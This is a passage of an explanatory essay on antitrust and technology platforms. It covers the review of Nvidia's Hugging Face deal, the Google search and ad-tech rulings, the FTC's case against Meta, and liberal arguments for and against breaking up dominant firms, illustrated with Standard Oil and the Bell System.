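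Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. The concentration index is little help here. A chip designer and a website for sharing models barely compete with each other, so their merger adds almost nothing to the index.

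Nvidia has good reason to keep the models on Hugging Face free and plentiful, because people need chips to run them, but less reason to help those models run well on other companies' chips. Under Nvidia's ownership, Hugging Face could, for example, make versions tuned for Nvidia's chips easier to find. The purchase would also end Hugging Face's rather neutral ownership, since its investors in 2024 included Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel, as well as Google's parent company.

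The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, citing Reuters, reports that officials are examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. French authorities are also investigating Nvidia. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit.

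In a $20 billion deal, Nvidia licensed the start-up Groq's technology and hired its top executives. The Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement over an outright purchase to avoid a merger review. In 2024, Microsoft similarly paid $650 million to license technology from the AI developer Inflection and hired most of its staff. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of training helped push Inflection and other small developers into such deals.

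Competition between AI developers may benefit customers less if the supply of chips remains concentrated. Goldstein and Salib, who limit their argument to models, concede that a dominant company elsewhere in the supply chain could take much of the profit from AI. So far, Nvidia looks more like a dominant company than any AI developer does.

### Signs that the model layer is tipping

Several existing measures could show whether one developer is pulling away from the others.

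| Measure | Latest figure | Sign of tipping |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the best model at some price | 8 in April 2026 | A lasting fall to one or two |
| How long a model stays among the best | A few months | More than a year |
| Delay before open-weight models catch up | About six months | A delay that grows with each generation |
| Customers still subscribing after a year | 20% to 45% | A sharp rise at one company, even when rivals release better models |
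| Prices adjusted for quality | Falling by about half each year | Rising prices while costs keep falling |

A long technical lead would be more worrying if other developers stopped trying to catch up because they no longer expected to recover the cost. The most direct sign of market power would be a developer raising its prices and keeping its customers even though rivals offered something similar. This would probably happen first with businesses, because a company that has rebuilt its work around one developer's agents would lose much more by switching than someone with a $30 subscription.

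## What can antitrust law do about a dominant platform?

American antitrust law allows a firm to hold a monopoly and profit from it, and prohibits only certain ways of gaining or keeping one. An AI developer that raised its prices and kept its customers would have market power, but would not be breaking the law. Since 2020, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce this law, have brought five monopoly cases against large technology companies. They have won two, both against Google, and neither judge agreed to break the company up.

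| Case | Complaint | Ruling on liability | Ruling on remedies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024: unlawful | September 2025 | Both sides have appealed |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025: not proved | None | The FTC has appealed |
| Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | April 2025: unlawful | September 2026 | Google has appealed |
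| Amazon | September 2023 | None yet | None yet | Awaiting trial |
| Apple | March 2024 | None yet | None yet | Awaiting trial |

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market. A plaintiff must define the market and show that the firm has monopoly power in it. No fixed market share establishes monopoly power, but courts still cite Judge Learned Hand's 1945 rule of thumb that 90% is enough, about 60% is doubtful and 33% is not enough.

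The plaintiff must also prove exclusionary conduct, which keeps rivals from competing effectively. The Supreme Court distinguishes this from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A firm may lawfully win 90% of the market by building the best search engine, but it breaks the law if it then uses contracts to cut rivals off from customers. Finally, the plaintiff must propose a remedy that fits the violation.

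European law differs mainly in its definition of misconduct. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position.

| Element | United States, Sherman Act section 2 | European Union, Article 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Monopoly power | Dominance, which courts presume at a 50% share |
| Conduct | Excluding rivals | Excluding rivals, or exploiting customers, for example through unfair prices |
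| Who decides | A court, after a lawsuit | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts |
| Fines | None in government civil suits | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue |

Antitrust cases often depend heavily on how the judge defines the market. To test whether a group of products is a market, economists ask whether a single firm controlling all of them could profit by raising the price slightly. If each product sells for $10 and costs $6 to supply, a 5% increase raises the profit on each sale from $4 to $4.50. The increase is profitable unless more than 11% of customers switch to products outside the group. If that many would switch, the group is too small to be a market, because products outside it are holding the price down.

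This test is hard to apply when the product is free. In the search case, the court looked instead at how people use search engines, whether the industry treats them as a distinct product, and how much it costs to build a search engine.

American courts also require more proof of causation for a break-up than for liability. A firm can be liable if its conduct was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly. For a structural remedy, which changes what a firm owns, the federal appeals court in Washington requires a "clearer indication of a significant causal connection". A government can therefore win its case but lack the proof for a break-up. The alternative is a conduct remedy, which changes how a firm behaves but leaves it whole.

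### Google's payments to be the default

Google pays browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022, according to *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). Many of the contracts ran for years and made Google the only preset search engine.

After a nine-week trial that began in September 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these contracts unlawfully maintained two monopolies, one in general search and one in the text ads that appear beside results. His later opinion on remedies in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) summarizes the reasons. The contracts covered about half of all US searches, and another 20% went to Google through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, leaving rivals to compete for roughly 30%.

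In Mehta's account, the contracts brought Google more searches, which gave it more data and advertising revenue, and Google used some of that revenue to pay for the next round of contracts. Without serious rivals, it could also raise the price of text ads. Investors saw little point in funding a new search engine.

In a court filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google argues that it won because Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" the search engine that their users liked best and that earned them the most. The U.S. Department of Justice replies in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) that even a firm with the best product and the best price may not use exclusionary contracts to hold rivals back.

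Mehta accepted part of Google's argument. He found that Google had the best search engine, had innovated consistently and had benefited from Microsoft's failure in smartphones. The experiments with Bing suggest that both sides are partly right, since some users preferred Google only until they tried Bing.

### What Mehta ordered and refused

The government asked for much more than an end to the exclusive contracts. Mehta granted some of its requests in a six-year order in September 2025.

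| Proposal | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| Ban exclusive contracts | Ordered. Contracts may not tie payments to keeping Google in place for more than a year |
| Ban payments for default placement | Refused for now |
| Sell Chrome | Refused |
| Sell Android if competition has not grown after five years | Refused |
| Share data about the web pages Google has indexed | Ordered, but only a single snapshot for each competitor |
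| Share data on users' searches and clicks | Ordered in part |
| Supply search results and ads to competitors | Ordered, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Show users a choice of search engines | Refused |

Mehta concluded that Google's contracts had contributed significantly to its dominance, but he refused to force a sale of Chrome, mainly because the causal link was not clear enough to justify one. Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020. Even if the contracts caused that whole increase, they would directly explain only 9 of the 89 points. Without them, Google might also have lost some of its original 80%, so their effect could be much larger, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

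He also thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Chrome relies on Google's systems for storage, security, account sign-in and updates, and he expected it to be a worse browser if separated from Google. The government had not claimed that it was illegal for Google to make its own search engine the default in Chrome. That weakens the legal case for a sale but not the economic one, since about a fifth of American searches go through that default.

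Sharing data was meant to undo an advantage the contracts had given Google. Competitors can use the snapshot of Google's index to learn which pages are worth collecting, but they still have to collect them themselves. A competitor can build an index that answers about 80% of searches fairly quickly, but the rarer 20% are much harder to answer. Mehta expected small search engines to benefit most, which fits the experiment at Cliqz. The Bing data suggest that Google's closest rival would gain very little.

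Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, warned that Google would invest less in search if it had to share the results of that investment. The government's economist, Dr. Chipty, replied that stronger competitors would force Google to keep improving. Mehta mostly agreed with Chipty, but he reduced the risk to investment by excluding from the sharing requirement data that reflected Google's engineering more than its number of users.

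### The dispute over banning payments

Ending exclusivity does not stop Google from outbidding its rivals to be the default search engine on a phone. Suppose Google earns $100 a year from each user and Bing would earn $60 from the same searches, because it attracts fewer advertisers. If Bing became the default, half the users would switch back to Google. The default would then be worth $30 per user to Bing and $50 to Google. Google could outbid Bing however many people switched back, as long as it earned more from each search.

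Mehta recognised this problem and called the reasons for a payment ban sound, but he rejected the ban. He expected phone makers and browser developers to keep Google as the default even without payment, because it was the best search engine. Google would then get the same searches for free and could invest the savings in extending its lead. Without the payments, phone makers might raise prices, and small browser developers might struggle to survive.

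Vaheesan objects that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without Google's money. He works at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies and filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases. His objection is convincing for those three companies but not for Mozilla, which gets most of its income from Google. A narrower ban could exempt small browser developers, but if Apple still kept Google as the default, Google would keep the money it now pays Apple.

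Competition from AI also made Mehta more cautious. No witness at the 2023 trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but they came up in the first witness's testimony at the 2025 remedies hearing. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's US searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI summaries.

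Mehta extended parts of the order to AI products. Google cannot, for example, require phone makers to install its Gemini app in return for access to its app store, and AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can also qualify for Google's data. But he thought the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI made a payment ban less necessary, because a well-funded rival with a better product might be able to outbid Google.

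The Justice Department draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that Google could use its payments to shut out AI rivals while they are still becoming established, so waiting could waste a rare chance. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that Mehta's hopes for AI have already proved wrong. Google's steady share of search seems to support this view, but that figure leaves out chatbots, so it doesn't show whether AI has weakened Google.

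### The search appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and the government in February. Google wants the appeals court in Washington to overturn the whole ruling. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) takes the opposite side to Vaheesan and supports Google, arguing that the order to share data goes too far because it has no causal connection to the violations. Mehta answers such arguments by saying that the contracts gave Google more searches, and therefore more data, so it should not keep all of that advantage.

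The government's appeal no longer asks for a sale of Chrome, only for the payment ban. The Justice Department cites a 1961 Supreme Court ruling against the chemical company du Pont to argue that a judge must first decide which remedies would restore competition. It says the judge may choose between remedies based on the harm they would do to others only if more than one would work. Mehta refused the ban because it might harm Apple and others, without first deciding whether competition could recover without it.

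The government has a strong argument, because Mehta wrote that continued payments could make his other remedies less effective. But he also expected a ban on them to raise Google's profits at first, which is a reason to doubt it would restore competition. If the appeals court agrees with the government, it might well send the question back to him instead of ordering a ban.

The appeal was still pending in early December 2026. Both sides had asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that the court usually takes about a year from the notice of appeal to a decision. This appeal seems likely to take longer.

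### Google's advertising tools

The second case concerns advertisements on news sites and other web pages. When someone opens a page, the publisher's ad server offers the empty space for sale, and an ad exchange auctions it to advertisers before the page finishes loading. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. It also owns tools that advertisers use to bid, so it works for both the seller and the buyer while running the auction.

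In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for ad servers and exchanges, and had tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. Publishers needed AdX to reach the many advertisers who bid through Google, but could make full use of it only if they also used DFP. Rival ad servers therefore lost customers even when publishers liked them better.

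Google also gave AdX advantages in the auctions. One policy, called Last Look, let AdX see the best competing bid before making its own. If another exchange offered $2 and an advertiser on AdX was willing to pay $3, AdX could win with $2.01. The publisher lost most of the $1 difference, and rival exchanges had less reason to bid high.

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX, its ad exchange, and publish the code that picks the winning ad in DFP, its ad server for publishers. If that was not enough, the department wanted Google to sell the rest of DFP. Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected all three proposals on September 2, 2026. Her full opinion became public two weeks later.

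### Why Brinkema refused a sale

According to Montoya, Brinkema thought that separating the businesses would be too complex, and that rules on data sharing and compatibility could serve the same purpose. She also accepted Google's argument that courts do not order companies to sell businesses in tying cases. That argument has some logic, because a court can end a tie by letting customers buy each product separately. But Brinkema had also found that Google monopolised both markets, and offering the products separately does not by itself remove those monopolies.

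Nobody had committed to buying AdX. Interested companies told the court they could not commit before examining the business, which is normal in a large purchase. Brinkema saw the lack of a buyer as a sign that a sale might not work. According to Digiday, she had noted during the trial that a buyer such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review. Montoya thinks it unreasonable to expect a buyer before the court has ordered a sale. She is right about how such deals work, but a judge still has to consider the risk that no suitable buyer will come forward.

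Two other facts favoured Google. Its vice president for regulatory affairs, Mulholland (2025), points out that the court did not find that Google's acquisitions had harmed competition, which made it harder to justify undoing them. According to Google's court brief, the government's lead economist testified that well-designed and enforced conduct remedies would make a sale unnecessary.

Brinkema also considered speed, suggesting that conduct remedies would work sooner than a break-up followed by years of appeals, AdExchanger reports. She thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising, although she acknowledged that it had made less progress there than in search.

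According to Montoya, Brinkema instead ordered Google to let publishers reach its advertisers without using AdX, and to let advertisers reach publishers on DFP without it. DFP must work as well with other exchanges as with AdX, and must share data with those exchanges in real time. Google's main tool for small advertisers may not favour AdX or DFP, except where this helps an advertiser meet its goals for return on spending. A monitor and a technical committee will check that Google complies.

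The order lasts six years, as Google proposed, not the 15 the government wanted. It does not require DV360, the tool that large advertisers use, to share data or provide compatibility. Montoya thinks the changes give competitors a real opening, but she criticises Brinkema for rejecting almost all of the proposed protections against retaliation.

The hardest question is whether anyone can enforce the order. The Justice Department warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways that outsiders would struggle to detect. Google estimates that the exchange handles 55 million requests a second. A monitor can compare large samples of bids, but Google can keep changing the system being checked. Montoya notes that Google had invented new tactics before when customers objected to old ones.

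Selling AdX would remove Google's reason to favour it, since another company would collect the profit. Google would still have a reason to favour its remaining tools, so some supervision would probably still be necessary. The U.S. Department of Justice warned that conduct remedies would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats". But judges who order a sale also have to decide which engineers, data and code go to the buyer, and they can't easily reverse a mistake.

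Vaheesan argues that the Supreme Court settled this question in the du Pont case. The Court called divestiture, or forced sale, the "most effective" antitrust remedy and held that hardship to the defendant is no reason to withhold effective relief. This answers the complaint that a sale would be too much work for Google, but does not fully address the concern that a botched sale would harm the publishers and advertisers it was meant to help.

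### The European Commission's position on ad tech

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, examined the same tools and reached a different preliminary conclusion. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion. According to Digiday's *Google, the ‘Teflon monopolist,’ braces for even more challenges*, it found that DFP gave AdX an unfair advantage in bidding and that Google's buying tools largely steered advertisers to AdX. The Commission gave Google 60 days to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest.

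*A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that only selling part of the business would solve the problem. One reason the Commission disagrees with the American court is that it found a broader violation. The court did not hold Google's tools for advertisers unlawful, whereas the Commission objected to Google combining the roles of buyer, seller and auctioneer. A company in all three roles has a conflict of interest even if it treats each product separately.

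European law also makes a sale a last resort. The Commission can order a sale only if no conduct remedy would work equally well, or if an equally effective conduct remedy would burden the firm more. Google can now point to the American order as a less drastic remedy. If the Commission still orders a sale, it will have to explain why an order like the American one would not be enough in Europe.

The fine alone probably will not change much. Google sells nearly $400 billion of advertising a year, so €2.95 billion is about three days of sales.

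### Why the FTC lost against Meta

The FTC accused Meta of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, had written in 2008 that "it is better to buy than compete". But the case depended on which market Meta allegedly had a monopoly in, and when it had one.

The FTC defined the market as personal social networking, meaning apps that people use mainly to keep up with friends and family. That definition included Snapchat but left out TikTok and YouTube. Suppose people spend 80 minutes a day on Meta's apps, 20 on Snapchat and 100 on TikTok and YouTube. Meta has 80% of the time spent in the FTC's market, but only 40% if the market also includes TikTok and YouTube.

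Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that TikTok and YouTube do compete with Meta. By then, only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, went to looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok. People also moved between the apps when one became unavailable, for example after India banned TikTok in 2020. The survey by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues also suggests that the apps compete, since young Americans tended to value Instagram more if everyone lost TikTok.

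The FTC also had to prove that Meta still had monopoly power, because it had sued under a law that lets it seek a court order when a firm "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules. Proving that Meta had been a monopolist ten years earlier would not have been enough, so Boasberg did not have to decide whether it had been.

This requirement makes sense because breaking up a company that already faces strong competition would do little for its users. But it also means that a firm can benefit from an unlawful monopoly for years and escape a break-up once the market changes. The FTC reviewed both purchases when Meta made them and let them go ahead. It did not sue until 2020, when TikTok was already popular.

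The FTC has appealed. In August 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce (a business group) and others urged the court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. They dispute the FTC's view of competition in social media and its interpretation of the law it sued under.

### The cases against Amazon and Apple

The remaining two cases depend more on how a platform treats the businesses that rely on it. The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, and of pushing sellers to buy its warehousing and delivery services to make their products eligible for Prime, its subscription service. The Justice Department accuses Apple of limiting apps, messaging and accessories that would make it easier to leave the iPhone.

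The government's cases against Amazon and Apple have not yet gone to trial. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three attempts to break up large technology companies so far, all unsuccessful. But the government could still win useful conduct remedies against Amazon and Apple. For example, a court that agreed with the FTC could bar Amazon from penalising sellers who offer discounts elsewhere, without breaking up the company.

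### How delay helps the defendant

The final judgment in the search case came in December 2025, more than five years after the complaint. By then, Google's contracts had protected its position for over a decade. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google was still arguing with the government in October 2026 over how to carry out the order.

Delay can make a remedy seem unnecessary as well as postpone it, because the market may change greatly during the case. The rise of TikTok had this effect in the case against Meta, and the rise of chatbots partly had it in the case against Google. Such new competition is good for users, but the prospect of it gives a dominant firm a reason to prolong the case. Judges also have to predict the market's future from evidence that covers it only up to the trial.

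Some of the delay comes from protections that any defendant should have, including the right to appeal, and some comes from the difficulty of the evidence. According to the Justice Department, Google added to that difficulty by systematically destroying internal messages, and continued to do so for years after it had a legal duty to keep them.

A firm may also find it profitable to break the law if the worst outcome is an order to stop. Suppose an exclusionary contract adds $2 billion a year to its profits and the firm uses it for ten years before a court bans it. The firm keeps $20 billion, less its legal costs. The search order does not seem to have frightened investors. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that shares in Google's parent company rose 45% in the year after the order, though enthusiasm for AI probably explains much of that.

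Private lawsuits can make breaking the law more expensive. American law lets victims of an antitrust violation claim three times what they lost, so a contract that earned $20 billion at customers' expense could in principle cost the company $60 billion. Publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail are suing Google for damages in New York over its advertising tools. They have asked the judge not to postpone the trial while Google appeals Brinkema's ruling, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

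## Why do many liberals object to breaking up firms, and does the record support them?

The judges in the two Google cases refused to break the company up mainly because the proof of causation was weak or a sale looked risky. Many liberals would object to a breakup even if the proof were good and a buyer were willing. "Liberal" here means the tradition of limited government and free markets that runs from Adam Smith to Friedrich Hayek, not the American left. Smith and most of his successors disliked monopolists, but many liberals expect a government that splits up companies to do more harm than the companies would.

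Liberals who object to breaking up firms give at least five reasons. They argue that dominance is temporary, that large firms usually owe their size to efficiency, that courts make lasting mistakes, that forced division violates property rights, and that enforcement gives the state a power it will misuse. Past break-ups can help test the first three claims but are less useful for testing the other two, which concern rights and the nature of government.

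### Dominance that passes and size that firms earn

The economist Joseph Schumpeter (1950), in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, described capitalism as an evolutionary process, a "perennial gale of creative destruction". In his account, the competition that matters comes from new products and new kinds of business, so a small shop has more to fear from a department store or a mail-order company than from the shop next door. A monopolist in such an economy has to keep improving, and its profits help pay for risky inventions. Schumpeter opposed indiscriminate trust-busting but not all regulation of big business, a more modest position than some of his admirers take.

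MySpace and BlackBerry fit this account well, but Google's position in search does not, or not yet. Schumpeter's theory doesn't specify when a leader should fall, so a long-lasting monopoly cannot refute it, and the theory is a poor guide to how long a government should wait before intervening.

Harold Demsetz defended large firms on other grounds. Economists had noticed that industries with few firms earned higher profits, and many concluded that the firms were avoiding competition with each other. According to *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, Demsetz heard a claim that General Motors was the only car maker making money. If the car makers had been keeping prices high together, the small ones should have profited too.

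In 1973 Demsetz reported that large firms had lower costs than small ones in concentrated industries, but not in unconcentrated ones. He concluded that some firms had become large and profitable because they had found better ways of making things. If so, breaking them up would raise costs. Sam Peltzman found in 1977 that concentration was linked to higher prices, but much more strongly to lower costs.

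Demsetz's comparison helps to distinguish efficiency from collusion among several firms, but not from exclusion by a single firm, which also produces a profitable leader and struggling small competitors. A firm can also become more efficient by excluding others, as when Google's default contracts brought it more data.

### Whether a court's mistakes outlast a monopoly

The most influential objection in American law comes from Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge. *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook 1984) compares the mistake of condemning conduct that helps consumers with the mistake of excusing conduct that harms them. Easterbrook argued that courts should lean toward acquittal. A wrongful condemnation binds later courts, so every other firm loses the practice, whereas a wrongful acquittal leaves in place a monopoly whose high prices attract competitors.

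Suppose a mistaken break-up does 100 units of harm once, and leaving a harmful monopoly alone does 10 units a year. The two mistakes are equally harmful if the monopoly would have lasted ten more years. If it would have lasted 30, leaving it alone does three times as much harm.

A judge also has to allow for doubt about whether the firm is harmful at all. If the probability of harm is p, and dominance would otherwise last D more years, a break-up is the better bet when

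p × 10 × D > (1 − p) × 100.

| Probability that the firm is harmful | Years of further dominance that justify a break-up |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 2.5 |
| 50% | More than 10 |
| 20% | More than 40 |

These figures assume that a justified break-up always works. If it restores competition only half the time and otherwise does nothing, the required number of years doubles. Only the years after the court's order count, so a slow case weakens the argument for a break-up even when the firm has dominated for decades.

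The argument therefore depends heavily on how long dominance lasts. Easterbrook (1981) wrote that persistent monopoly power "should be rare indeed", because rivals would notice the profits and enter the market. By 1984 he conceded that the long run "may be a long time coming". Network effects and default settings are reasons to expect a longer wait in technology than in, say, groceries.

Easterbrook's case also depends on how common harmful conduct is. He gives the example of tying, in which a firm sells one product only to customers who also buy another. If 5% of such arrangements did harm and courts got 10% of cases wrong, then out of 1,000 arrangements the courts would condemn 45 harmful ones and 95 harmless ones. But if half of the arrangements were harmful, the same courts would condemn 450 harmful ones and 50 harmless ones.

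Break-up cases are probably closer to the second example. Governments bring very few, against firms that have held most of a market for years. Easterbrook himself would have courts first ask whether the firm has market power and whether it could profit by harming consumers, and he would let most cases end there. A case against a dominant platform could easily continue past those questions. His argument is therefore stronger against broad bans on common business practices than against splitting up a proven monopolist.

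Easterbrook also preferred acquittal because he counted the loss from monopoly pricing as smaller than the loss from condemning an efficient practice. If a practice saves $1 on each of 100 units, condemning it wastes $100. If a monopolist instead raises its price $1 above cost and loses ten sales, society loses only about $5, the benefit those ten buyers would have gained. The other 90 buyers pay $90 more in total, but Easterbrook left this out because the firm gains what they lose. Anyone who thinks the firm had no right to the $90 will find monopoly much more costly than he did.

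Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, accepts the method of comparing errors but disputes two assumptions behind the argument, that markets reliably correct themselves and that bad precedents outlast market power. Easterbrook's own footnotes support Baker on precedents. They record that the Supreme Court abandoned one mistaken antitrust rule after ten years and another after 37. Those are long times, but some monopolies have lasted as long.

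The same reasoning now appears in debates about AI. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, Abbott (2026) warns that wrongly blocking useful conduct could keep innovations from ever reaching the market.

### Property rights and the power to punish

Some liberals would reject a forced break-up even if it made everyone richer. Robert Nozick gave the philosophical basis for this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquire justly or receive through voluntary exchange. If a million people each choose to pay 25 cents to watch a basketball star, he is entitled to the $250,000, however unequal the result. A firm that wins 90% of a market through voluntary sales would similarly be entitled to keep its business intact.

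Nozick's framework leaves some room for a break-up. He allowed the state to correct past injustice, which could justify breaking up a firm that grew by fraud or force. This is harder to apply to Google, whose partners signed their contracts willingly. Nozick also held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. In his view, the inventor of a new drug may charge what he likes, because other people are no worse off than if he had never invented it. A new platform is like the drug, but it arguably becomes more like the water hole once its growth has driven out the alternatives people used before.

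Owners also lose less in a break-up than the term implies. When AT&T, the American telephone company, was split in 1984, its shareholders received shares in the seven new regional companies. They still owned the businesses but lost the right to run them together. Nozick could reply that this right also belonged to them and that the court was wrong to take it away.

The economist Milton Friedman began his career as a great supporter of antitrust law, but came to believe that it did far more harm than good. In a talk published in 1999, he said that antitrust laws tended to be "taken over by the people they were supposed to regulate and control", which economists call regulatory capture. He warned the computer industry that it would regret inviting the government to sue Microsoft, since "antitrust very quickly becomes regulation".

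Hayek worried more about discretion. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he objected to officials deciding which particular companies had grown too large. Firms know in advance what a general rule against price-fixing forbids, but they can't predict what size an official will object to. Officials with that discretion can spare their friends and threaten their critics. This is a good reason to require a published standard, a trial and an appeal, though these also cause delay.

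### Liberals who feared private power

Other liberals have thought that monopolists threaten freedom much as governments do. Senator John Sherman, defending the antitrust act that bears his name, told Congress that people who would not submit to an emperor "should not submit to an autocrat of trade". In *Liberty versus Monopoly*, Posner and Weyl call on libertarians to return to this older view.

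They compare monopoly to a private tax. If a product costs $10 to supply and a monopolist charges $12, buyers pay as much as they would under a 20% sales tax, except that the $2 goes to the firm's owners. An employer with little competition for workers can pay them less, which has the same effect as a tax on wages. Liberals who oppose high taxes because they discourage work and take people's earnings should also oppose monopoly pricing and this power over wages.

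Posner and Weyl also explain why many liberals came to think otherwise. Henry Simons, who taught Friedman at the University of Chicago, argued in 1934 for a vigorous antitrust policy and wanted the government to own railways and utilities where competition could not work. This position was awkward for people who feared a powerful state. Aaron Director, a later Chicago economist, gave them a way out by arguing that monopolies were naturally unstable. Posner and Weyl reply that monopoly looked weak in the 1950s because the government had been enforcing the law, and they compare Director's followers to people who see little crime in a city and decide it needs no police.

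The comparison is a fair warning, but Posner and Weyl's evidence is weaker than their logic. They say the private "tax" rose from about 20% in the 1950s and 1960s to nearly 70%. That estimate comes from an early version of the markup research that Benkard and colleagues later challenged. They also quote Friedman as calling private unregulated monopoly "the least of the evils", but he was comparing it with public ownership and regulation in markets where technology makes a single supplier the natural outcome.

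Posner and Weyl do not want to break up firms that are more efficient because of their scale. They would rather restrain technology platforms by blocking acquisitions of young rivals and encouraging counterweights, such as unions of people who supply data.

Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, went further and attacked what he called the "curse of bigness". He thought many giant companies had grown by buying competitors and were too large to run well. This answers the efficiency argument Demsetz made decades later, but it applies poorly to software, where serving one more customer costs almost nothing. Brandeis's political argument does not depend on giant companies being badly run. He thought people whose living depended on a giant company could not act as independent citizens, and he distrusted big government for similar reasons.

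The economist Luigi Zingales worries about firms that turn money into political power. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), he describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that came to rule Florence, in which a firm uses its profits to win favourable laws and then uses those laws to earn more profits. Zingales and Friedman agree that companies can capture governments, but Friedman wanted to reduce the power officials hold, while Zingales wants to reduce the money and influence companies can use to capture it.

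One episode supports both of them. In April 1971 President Nixon told the Justice Department to drop an appeal in an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT. He soon backed down, but the department settled its cases against the company that summer, around the time that an ITT subsidiary pledged money for the Republican convention. Investigators never proved that the settlement was made in exchange for the pledge.

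A final reply comes from the republican tradition in philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. A slave with a kind master who never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. An app developer who depends on a single store is in a milder version of this position, even if the store's owner has always treated the developer well.

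Pettit's definition explains what might be wrong with a monopoly that charges nothing and abuses nobody, but it does not show that a break-up would help. If a court splits a national monopoly into regional ones, each customer still depends on one company. The definition also applies to a government that can dismantle any firm it likes, so a republican would want strict legal limits on that power.

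### Standard Oil

In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies. Standard had refined roughly 90% of America's oil around 1880, and had used its control of pipelines and its deals with railways to keep competitors out. By 1911 its share had fallen to about 65%, as rivals grew up around new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere. Competition was reducing Standard's dominance, as Schumpeter and Easterbrook would expect, but after 30 years the company still refined most of the country's oil.

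Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, also studied invention after the Standard Oil case. They compared technical fields related to oil with neighbouring fields and found that the two followed similar paths from 1895 to 1912. Patents in the oil-related fields then rose by 14.9% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%).

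The break-up may have helped, but the 14.9% estimate could easily overstate its effect. Few early records name a patent's owner, so Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a field as oil-related if it had an oil patent between 1931 and 1940. A field where oil research grew after 1911, for any reason, was more likely to meet that condition. Car ownership was also rising quickly and creating new demand for petrol, which could explain some of that growth.

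A story in Daniel Yergin's history *The Prize* (1991) suggests how the breakup of Standard Oil might have helped. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana subsidiary, had found a way to get more petrol from each barrel of oil, but head office refused to pay for it. The Indiana company went ahead once it was independent. When 34 companies can each decide for themselves, at least one will probably take up a good idea that a single head office could have stopped.

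### The Bell patents

The Bell System, owned by AT&T, ran most of America's telephone service and made most of the equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor and the solar cell. In 1949 the government sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric. The Defense Department lobbied against a split because it considered Bell vital to national security. The case ended in 1956 with a milder settlement that required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of industries other than telecommunications.

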